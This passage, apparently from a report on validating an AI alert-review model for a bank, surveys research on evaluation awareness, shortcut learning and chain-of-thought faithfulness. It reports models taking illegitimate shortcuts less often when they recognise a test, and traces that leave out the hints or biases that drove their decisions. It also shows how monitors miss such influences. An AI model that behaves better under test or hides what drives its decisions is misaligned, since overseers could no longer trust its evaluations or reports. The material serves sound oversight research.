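A small experiment suggests that a newer Claude model changes its behaviour more than its predecessor did when told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, took it 57% and 53% of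 the time. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 supports the same conclusion. In 43% of audit transcripts, tools that read the model's internal activity linked a specific choice the model made to its recognition that it was being tested, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about how much those choices changed or in which direction.

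Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a wrong description of the purpose pushed its results the other way. Knecht and colleagues likewise found that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

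These results are consistent with each other if the model's behavior depends on what it infers the tester wants. If the bank's model inferred that a batch of files was a test of how well it catches launderers, it might escalate more of them than it would in ordinary use. The bank would then underestimate the model's miss rate.

An average score cannot reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, however many cases it covers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical models. One always behaves well in tests and never in use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. They get the same score when averaged over equal numbers of test and live cases. The paper also considers a safety limit of 10%. A model that misbehaves in 5% of test cases appears to meet this limit, but if recognising the test reduces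 misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, the model misbehaves in 25% of cases in use.

A reasoning trace would help a little in detecting whether a model recognises a test, because models sometimes write that they appear to be in one. The Beam model's developers count such remarks in safety tests and in live traffic, and treat a higher count in the tests as a sign that the tests look artificial. A bank without traces can't make that comparison, but the loss is limited because, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions, a model may recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic, using tools that read a model's internal activity, found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test, 16% of those from a test of destructive actions and under 1% of real conversations. They conclude that models recognise tests much more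 often than they mention it.

The bank has one advantage over most of these researchers, whose tests are largely coding tasks and invented dilemmas. It can send real past alerts through the same software, in the same format and with the same instructions as live ones, so little except the old dates would distinguish the test from live use. Invented alerts are riskier. If a bank is short of suspicious cases and writes a few thousand of its own, the model may well detect that they are too tidy to be real.

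### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can pass a fair test by relying on something that happens to correlate with the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Two studies of pneumonia, from before the era of language models, remain the standard examples.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a US research project from the 1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Another model consisted of rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

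Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, but only because of how they were treated. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because they were predicted to be at low risk would have withheld the treatment that lowered their death rate. Nobody could tell whether the neural network had also learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, or had learned other rules as bad, so the team judged it too risky to use on patients.

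More test cases from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients there did die less often. The model accurately predicted who would die under current care, but the hospital needed to know who would be safe at home. The bank could make a similar mistake. If customers with a private banker seldom turn out to be laundering money, that may be because the banker asks questions early. A model that learns to close these customers' alerts will look accurate until the bank relies on those results to let the bankers stop asking questions.

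John Zech and colleagues studied a different kind of shortcut in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% of the images showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai hospital in New York, where 34% did. The network had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those two institutions, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

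Part of the explanation is that networks could tell where an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other institution, without looking at the lungs, would have produced an AUROC of 0.86 on the combined data. The test images came from the same two places as the training images, so this shortcut worked just as well in the test.

Testing at a third hospital exposed this shortcut, and a bank can similarly test its model on alerts from another country or a later year. It can also change one feature of a file, such as the earlier alert, and see whether the recommendation changes. Both methods require someone to suspect a shortcut first. In Caruana's case, that person could read the rule. A written trace can also hint at a shortcut, though models also reach correct answers through traces that contain errors.

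### The case for trusting results

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that people can responsibly use a model without understanding how it works. His argument starts from how medicine works in practice.

Doctors often don't know why a treatment helps. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still haven't settled how it works. Psychiatrists rely on it because patients who take it do better. A rule against treatments that nobody can explain would have denied both drugs to millions of people.

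Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning of sudden death, and they widely used drugs that suppressed them. Anyone judging the drugs by this explanation would have approved them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

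London concludes from this that whenever knowledge of causes is patchy, careful measurement of results deserves more trust than a plausible story about their causes. He applies this principle to machine learning, arguing that if proper checks have shown a model to be more accurate than the alternatives for a particular task, insisting on an explanation may give people a feeling of understanding but lead to more deaths. He thinks regulators should restrict each model to the tasks for which somebody has demonstrated its accuracy and reliability.

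The argument applies strongly to validators, who can easily give a fluent rationale too much weight. "The deposits are in line with a restaurant's trade" is the sort of plausible story that London distrusts. The bank cannot observe its human investigators' thinking either, and it judges them largely by their results.

Even the asthma case is weaker evidence against London than it first appears. The researchers tested predictions on past patients, whereas London has clinical trials in mind, which measure what happens when people act on a decision. A trial that sent asthma patients home on the model's advice would have revealed the danger, but only through terrible harm to patients. The equivalent in banking would be to let the model decide a random share of alerts while investigators review the same alerts in full. The bank would learn what the model misses without leaving any suspicious alert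 unreviewed.

The analogy to clinical trials is weaker when failures are rare. Trials are good at measuring average benefits but poor at finding uncommon harms, which is why Eypasch and colleagues warned surgeons that a record without complications does not prove a procedure is safe. Regulators address this by monitoring treatments after approving them, which works partly because patients who are harmed tend to go back to a doctor. A bank gets no such feedback when a model wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, because the launderer won't report the mistake.

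Drugs also tend to act continuously. A slightly larger dose usually has a slightly larger effect, and a treatment that works on several thousand adults will probably work on the next one, whose body is much like theirs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software offers no such assurance, because a particular combination of inputs can cause a failure even when every similar combination works. A language model may be less brittle than flight software, but nobody has shown that its behaviour on 3,000 files carries over to unfamiliar ones as reliably as a drug's effect carries over to new patients. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a drug does not.

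The largest difference is that aspirin hasn't changed since 1899, so every trial has added to what doctors know about it, whereas a bank has to gather at least some of its evidence again whenever the provider replaces the model. London's argument therefore applies best to a bank that can keep one version for a long time. If the bank used the same version for two years, had reliable answers to check it against, and found no misses among 2,000 suspicious alerts, it could be 95% confident that the model misses no more than about 1 in 670 such alerts.

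## How much does reading the reasoning help a reviewer?

A validator needs thousands of alerts to count mistakes because mistakes are rare, but the fault behind them may be much more common. A model that relies on old, closed alerts will usually still reach the right answer, since most alerts are innocent. But each time it relies on them, its reasoning trace may contain a line like "the analyst closed it. Probably fine then." A validator who can read the traces might therefore find the fault in cases where it caused no mistake.

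### How many test cases a trace can save

Suppose the fault shows in the reasoning of 1 case in 50 but spoils the result in only 1 in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the validator needs n cases:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

The clean-test formula applies here too, with q as the chance that a single case reveals the fault. A validator who checks only results has a q of 1/1,000 and needs 2,995 cases. One who reads the traces and never overlooks the fault has a q of 1/50 and needs 149. If reviewers notice the fault half the time, q is 1/100 and they need 299 cases, about a tenth as many as checking results alone. If they noticed it only one time in 20, reading the traces would not reduce the number of cases needed.

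The bank could save even more than this suggests, because a reader can spot reliance on an old decision in any alert, without knowing the right answer. The bank can count misses only among the 2% of alerts that are suspicious. It would collect 299 traces in just over two days.

The gain vanishes if the fault leaves no mark in the text. If the model relies on the March alert but never writes about it, q is zero however carefully people read. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives a related condition that a trace must meet before it can help a reviewer. With X as the prompt, Z as the trace and O as the output, the following quantity has to be above zero:

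I(Z; O | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H stands for uncertainty, so the formula measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the prompt. The value would be zero if the model wrote the same paragraph about seasonal trade on every run, whatever it then recommended. A positive value doesn't show that the trace would reveal a fault, because a trace can make the recommendation predictable and still omit the fault.

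### What a reviewer misses without the trace

One way to measure what traces add is to give a model a misleading hint, select the cases where the hint influenced its answer, and check the trace and the answer for an acknowledgement of that influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such a test on open-weight reasoning models. A reviewer who read only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases where the trace contained an acknowledgement, and more than 90% for two of the models. Only 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement in the answer but not in the trace. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither contained one, so reading the traces would not have helped.

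An earlier closed alert works much like a hint for the bank's model. If the stated rationale doesn't mention the alert, that is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

Other faults are easier to see in a model's actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares AI reviewers that saw only a model's actions, only its trace, or all its messages. The models under review were small and used recurrent depth. Reviewers generally did much worse with actions alone, but the results varied widely by task. For the larger model, running four passes per token, the actions-only score was about 4% on the health and safety tasks and at least 80% on three others. A bank should therefore identify the faults it is looking for before deciding how much it needs the trace.

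A trace can also conflict with the answer that follows it. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had one model check whether another model's steps supported its conclusion, without giving the checker the correct answer. Models sometimes worked out the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one that a confident user had suggested. Under this pressure, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96.2% to 90.2%, then recovered to 96.6% when the model revised its work after the check. The restaurant trace conflicts in a similar way, moving from "Looks like structuring" to "Close". A reviewer could question that step without knowing whether the restaurant was laundering money.

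The result also depended on which model was the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to resist bad suggestions when GPT-4o was the judge, but the stronger GPT-5.2 judged that it often gave in to them. These models are all old now, but a bank that uses a cheap model to review an expensive one could get the same false reassurance.

### How often is a right answer badly argued?

To find out how often a model reaches a right answer by bad reasoning, experts have to read the reasoning behind its right answers.

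In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 very hard physics questions and write out their working in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, and two AI models separately debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning.

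Most of those errors did not affect the answer. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to matter. Only two right answers, about 1%, rested on a bad argument. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model answered "falls" because the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

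*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning traces, where models did not use most of their mistaken steps to reach the final answer. A reviewer who finds an error in a trace therefore still has to work out whether the answer depends on it.

The physics results are also a reason for caution about the worked example, which assumed 20 visible faults for every wrong result. Of the 237 physics solutions, 107 contained errors and 83 had wrong answers, so a reviewer who caught every error would have found a problem only about 1.3 times as often as one who just checked the answers. Physics may be an unfavourable case for reading, because an error in a hard derivation usually makes the answer wrong, whereas a faulty way of reviewing alerts still gives the right result when the alert is a false alarm. A bank would have to measure the ratio for itself. It could start without the raw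 trace by asking its model to write out its working for a reader, as the models did in the physics solutions.

The evidence from medicine, law and finance is too thin to assume that the 16% applies there. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, an early study of GPT-4, two hospital physicians checked 100 of the model's diagnostic rationales for false logic and inaccuracies, and the study compared the rationales behind right and wrong answers. The physicians did not see the question or the correct diagnosis, so the outcome could not influence them, but they also could not notice anything the model had left out of the patient's case. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* scores models' reasoning against experts' rationales and describes a case in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer,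 but a single case does not show how often this happens in medicine.

### Reviewers who already know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the physics solutions to eight AI reviewers, at first without the correct answers. On average, the reviewers flagged 62% of the solutions that contained an error and 35% of those that didn't. The best reviewer, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the error-free ones. The average reviewer found the exact step containing the error in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

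The average reviewer noticed the fault in about half of the 24 right answers with faulty reasoning, which matches the rate assumed in the worked example. False alarms are a bigger problem. Of the 299 traces in that example, about six would contain the fault, and reviewers would notice three. At the average false-alarm rate, they would also flag about 100 sound traces, and someone would have to check each one. At Fable 5's false-alarm rate, they would flag 11 sound traces.

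When the reviewers also received the correct answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where a reviewer only has to notice that two answers differ. On solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the reviewers did no better than before, and perhaps slightly worse. A rule that flags every wrong answer without reading any reasoning would have scored 0.888.

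In a second experiment, the researchers told seven of the reviewers that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The reviewers' flag rate for these solutions was 39 percentage points lower than when they were given no answer. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% to 19%. In 98 of the 177 cases where a reviewer had previously identified the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution. When the researchers instead gave reviewers a sound solution and told them that a wrong answer was the correct one, the flag rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the reviewer blamed a step partway through the reasoning.

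A bank could easily repeat this experiment by accident. Suppose an investigator wrongly closed an alert three years ago, and the model now closes it too. A reviewer who sees the investigator's decision beside the trace will probably find the reasoning sound. It would be safer for reviewers to record a verdict on the reasoning before they see the old decision, and to keep that verdict. In the physics study, reviewers who learned the correct answer afterwards caught most of the wrong answers they had missed, but they also withdrew some valid objections to the reasoning behind right answers.

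### Do traces help people?

Fluent reasoning can mislead human reviewers in a different way, because it is persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which they could not have solved. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the question and answer. Other groups also saw the raw trace from DeepSeek's R1, a summary of it, or arguments that another model wrote afterwards. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people rejected can be calculated from the reported figures.

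| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Seeing the raw trace improved people's overall accuracy, but only because they accepted more right answers. They were no better at rejecting wrong ones, which is what the bank most needs from them when the model wrongly recommends closing an alert. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be chance, so the safest reading is that the trace didn't visibly help people catch errors. People who saw arguments for and against an answer did best on wrong answers, and a bank can generate such arguments without access to the trace.

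In a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people attempted ten logic problems of the kind used in US law school admissions. Those who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning trusted the system more than those who saw only its answers, but solved no more problems. People who saw full traces did worse than those who saw only answers. However, the traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see its answer, so the traces themselves may not have caused the worse results. All three groups overestimated how well they had done.

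People did much better when the reasoning was short and they could check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for planted errors in solutions of about four steps. When the solution was plain step-by-step text, they picked the right step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions. Slightly more people still preferred the planned format, so a bank shouldn't choose how to display traces based on its reviewers' preferences.

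The results of these experiments differ partly because only some readers could check the steps. Palod and colleagues likewise found that traces and summaries seemed most useful to people familiar with the problem. An experienced money-laundering investigator should therefore get more from a trace than the students did, although none of these experiments tested investigators.

Even expert reviewers may approve of reasoning because they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with the model's output influenced people's trust more than anything else, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But when an explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied less on wrong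 answers than they did with no explanation. This is a reason to show reviewers the raw trace, because its inconsistencies can warn them that an answer is wrong.

### Length and cost

Untidy traces are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), raters found R1's traces harder to follow and more frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long and repetitive, and had trouble following them when the model went back to correct itself. Several resorted to web searches and their own knowledge to check individual steps.

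A 3,000-token trace is about 2,250 words long and takes about 11 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. One person would need about 56 hours to read the 299 traces in the worked example, which is manageable for a model risk team. Reading all 50,000 traces from one year would take more than 9,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for five to six people. According to *ReasoningLens* (2026), traces now run to tens of thousands of tokens, and one of 30,000 tokens would take nearly two hours to read. These times don't include checking the traces against the file.

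Additional readers might disagree with one another. In a pilot for the physics study, trained annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error. A bank that wants to count faults in traces needs written rules for what counts as a fault, and a second reader for at least part of the sample.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing each trace into segments and sending them to different checkers: software for arithmetic, language models for simpler reasoning and people for the hardest parts. No checker would see the whole trace, which would also make the trace harder to copy. The physics study suggests that dividing traces could make errors harder to find. AI reviewers located the first error in 20% of faulty solutions when they saw one step at a time, without the later steps, compared with 26%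 when they saw the whole solution. Reliance on an old alert might be even harder to recognise from a fragment, because whether it matters depends on the rest of the case.

An AI reviewer could read all 50,000 traces and pass the doubtful ones to people, but price also matters. The judge that exposed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weakness cost Chang and Geng about 17 times as much as the one that missed it, and they used the more expensive judge for only part of their work.

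### What a summary loses

Summarising a reasoning trace makes it short enough to read, but the model that writes the summary may be less capable than the one that did the reasoning. In the exam experiment, for example, Palod and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to summarise DeepSeek R1's traces.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that summarising may remove hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper doesn't test this, though the invented summary of the restaurant trace illustrates it by leaving out the model's doubts. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), commercial summaries were about a fifth as long as the original reasoning, and one covered only the closing remarks on how to format the answer.

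Reasoning summaries are sometimes blank. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights with three sets of instructions. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of calls, depending on the instructions, even though the models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens. A bank that plans to rely on summaries should check early how many are empty, because the cases without a summary may differ from the rest.

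There is very little direct evidence on how many more errors reviewers miss when they read summaries instead of raw traces. In the exam experiment, people judged 56% of answers correctly with the summary and 60% with the raw trace, but they rejected wrong answers about equally often with either. Fernandes and colleagues used different models for their summaries and traces, so their results can't separate the effect of summarising from differences between the models. Yeadon and colleagues mention an evaluation by Andres Algaba and others of how much summaries and traces help a reader predict whether an answer is right. The benefit depended heavily on whether the reader could also see the question and on how capable the reader was.

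In the worked example, if the summarizer keeps the revealing line in one case out of five and reviewers notice it half the time, q falls to 1/500 and the validator needs 1,497 cases instead of 299. If the summarizer always drops the line, reviewers won't find the fault however many summaries they read.

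## Does a trace show why the model decided as it did?

Even a reviewer who reads every word of a raw trace may not learn why the model made its recommendation. A validator who obtains the full trace for the restaurant alert still faces three separate questions. The first is whether the written argument is valid, meaning that its steps fit the file and support the recommendation. The second is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the recommendation. The third is whether the model is monitorable, meaning that a reviewer can learn the particular fact they need. The answer to any one of these can be no even when the answers to the other two are yes.

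### Validity, faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose the model closed the restaurant alert because an analyst had closed a similar one in March, as its trace says. The trace is then faithful, and a reviewer can see that the model relied on the old decision. But the reasoning is bad, because the March decision doesn't explain the new deposits.

Suppose another restaurant's file includes card takings that fully account for its deposits. The model works through them correctly in its trace and ends with "close". But it would have closed the alert whatever the takings were, because the restaurant has held an account for 20 years. The argument in the trace is valid, and a reviewer can use it to check whether the model read the takings correctly. The trace is still unfaithful, because it omits the real reason for the decision.

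In a third case, the model follows money through 40 companies. It gets every step right and relies on all of the steps, so the trace is valid and faithful. But the trace is 30,000 tokens long, and the reviewer can't tell from it whether the model confused two companies with similar names.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* argues from two experiments that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the other. In one experiment, a DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers suppressed a pattern in its internal activity that they had linked to its written claims of finding a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference is modest evidence that the written step reflects something that affects the answer. Yet a jury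 of three AI reviewers graded only 42% of the analyses correctly despite having the reference answer, below the 53% it would have scored by marking every analysis "correct".

In the other experiment, the model answered exam questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option. An AI reviewer correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the hint had changed the answer and those where it had not. But anyone could have done the same without reading the trace, by comparing the final answer with the hinted one, so the perfect score is not evidence that the traces were faithful. The paper recommends that evaluators report separately on the links from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the reviewer's verdict.

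### Planted hints

The most common test of faithfulness is the misleading-hint test from the previous section. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
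4. An AI judge reads those traces and decides whether each one acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint switches 200 answers and 50 of their traces acknowledge it, the rate is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They found that models were influenced by suggested answers and by patterns in the position of the right answer, but never mentioned these influences in their written explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not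 evidence of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models released up to early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and in 69.7% of those cases the trace included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

These higher numbers don't show that traces have become more faithful. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young says the likely reasons are blunter hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge can change the score a great deal. For the professor hint, Young's main judge found acknowledgements in 53.9% of cases, while a second method found them in 97.3%. A bank that reads a single faithfulness percentage in a provider's documentation should ask how the provider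 measured it.

The hint most like the restaurant's March alert was a statement that the model had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation. Young's main judge found that traces acknowledged this hint only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate among the five kinds of hint it assessed.

### Influences that nobody planted

Similar omissions occur in decisions much closer to those a bank makes than artificial exam questions with planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave seven models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one detail. One sentence about an applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the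 time.

In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A reviewer who saw only one version would probably find the model's judgment reasonable.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) added irrelevant remarks, such as a patient's comment that Mercury is in retrograde, to several kinds of task. They kept the remarks that shifted a model's ratings, then gave the traces to an AI reviewer and told it exactly what to look for. The reviewer detected the influence in 46% of hiring cases and 42% of medical triage cases. For the Claude models, it received only summaries of the traces, as a bank's reviewer would.

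Duzan and Stickland then told the models to focus on substance and ignore extraneous context. Some remarks still shifted the ratings, but the reviewer now detected only 9% of these cases in hiring and 5% in triage. A bank could easily give its alert model the same instruction. The traces would look more disciplined, and the validator would find it harder to see the remaining bias.

None of this means that the models are hiding something on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models followed instructions about how to write their traces, such as avoiding a certain word, only 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score later in the year makes these results less reassuring. *The First Few Tokens Matter*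 (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) also found that leaving things out of a trace and adding things to it behave as separate abilities, so an average score can hide how well a model leaves things out.

### Cutting and altering the trace

Planted hints reveal what a trace omits. To find out whether the words in it make any difference, researchers change them and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with an early Anthropic model:

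- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer after two sentences out of five, the other three made no difference.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 24% of the 30% of people who own a television own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model carried the error forward and chose a different answer.
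- They replaced the trace with rows of dots, to test whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens in which to compute.
- They reworded the trace, to test whether the model was storing information in its choice of words.

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording it made little difference. On the algebra problems, at least, the model seemed to use the trace's meaning.

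A bank could apply the same tests to the restaurant alert. It could cut the trace after "Looks like structuring" and ask for a recommendation. If the model now recommended escalating, something later in the trace must have changed the outcome. The bank could then restore the trace, delete only the sentence about the March alert, and let the model continue. These tests require a trace the bank can read and edit, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

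*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that these tests cannot prove that the model used only the trace, or that the trace includes everything relevant. For example, the alert model might need its trace to add up nine deposits, but its decision might also depend on the customer's surname, which the trace doesn't mention.

This is one reason researchers disagree about how faithful traces are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes traces that fail the planted-hint test and replaces each with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the trace as faithful because the model depended on it. The hint test checks whether a trace discloses a particular influence, and a model can depend on a trace that leaves that influence out.

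*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) adds new reasons to the model's trace instead of removing existing ones. One inserted passage told the model to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such passages affected the answers, but the models did not disclose their influence.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using early answers and probes, which are small programs that estimate a model's answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader of the trace could, and the rest of the trace was mostly unnecessary for reaching it. On hard questions with several steps, the models worked out much more of the answer as they wrote. Stopping the model once the probe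 was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and up to 30% on the harder ones, at similar accuracy.

However, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost entirely in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. Such passages are therefore worth a reviewer's attention, even though much of the text around them may have had no effect.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

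A model can also depend on a trace whose argument is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated school mathematics problems to check every step without relying on experts. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of each organ in a manatee, and asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The software that generates the problems records which quantities each step needs, so it can check a trace line by line.

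The researchers trained a very small language model from scratch on problems that took up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested it on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no error in arithmetic or form. Finding the flaw required comparing the trace with the problem; usually, a step had used the wrong quantity. The answer can still be correct if, for example, the wrong and right quantities happen to be equal. A bank reviewer who checks the sums in a trace without opening the customer's file would miss these errors.

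Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces, or on none. They scrambled the opening sentences of some traces into nonsense and replaced others with traces from different problems.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
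| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on other problems' traces wrote only irrelevant traces but still answered 82% of the shorter problems correctly. The model with no traces did better, so most of those problems were easy enough to solve without writing. The scrambled traces are stronger evidence, because they helped the model even though no reader could follow them as an argument. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, against 25% for the model with no traces.

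Puduppully and colleagues do not claim to have measured faithfulness, and they warn against extrapolating from such a small model to leading ones. In the physics study described earlier, which used far more capable models, only about 1% of right answers rested on a bad argument. The finding most relevant to a bank is that traces became less reliable as problems grew longer than those in training. Finding sound traces on routine alerts therefore gives a validator little evidence about traces on complicated ones.

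### Is a trace an explanation?

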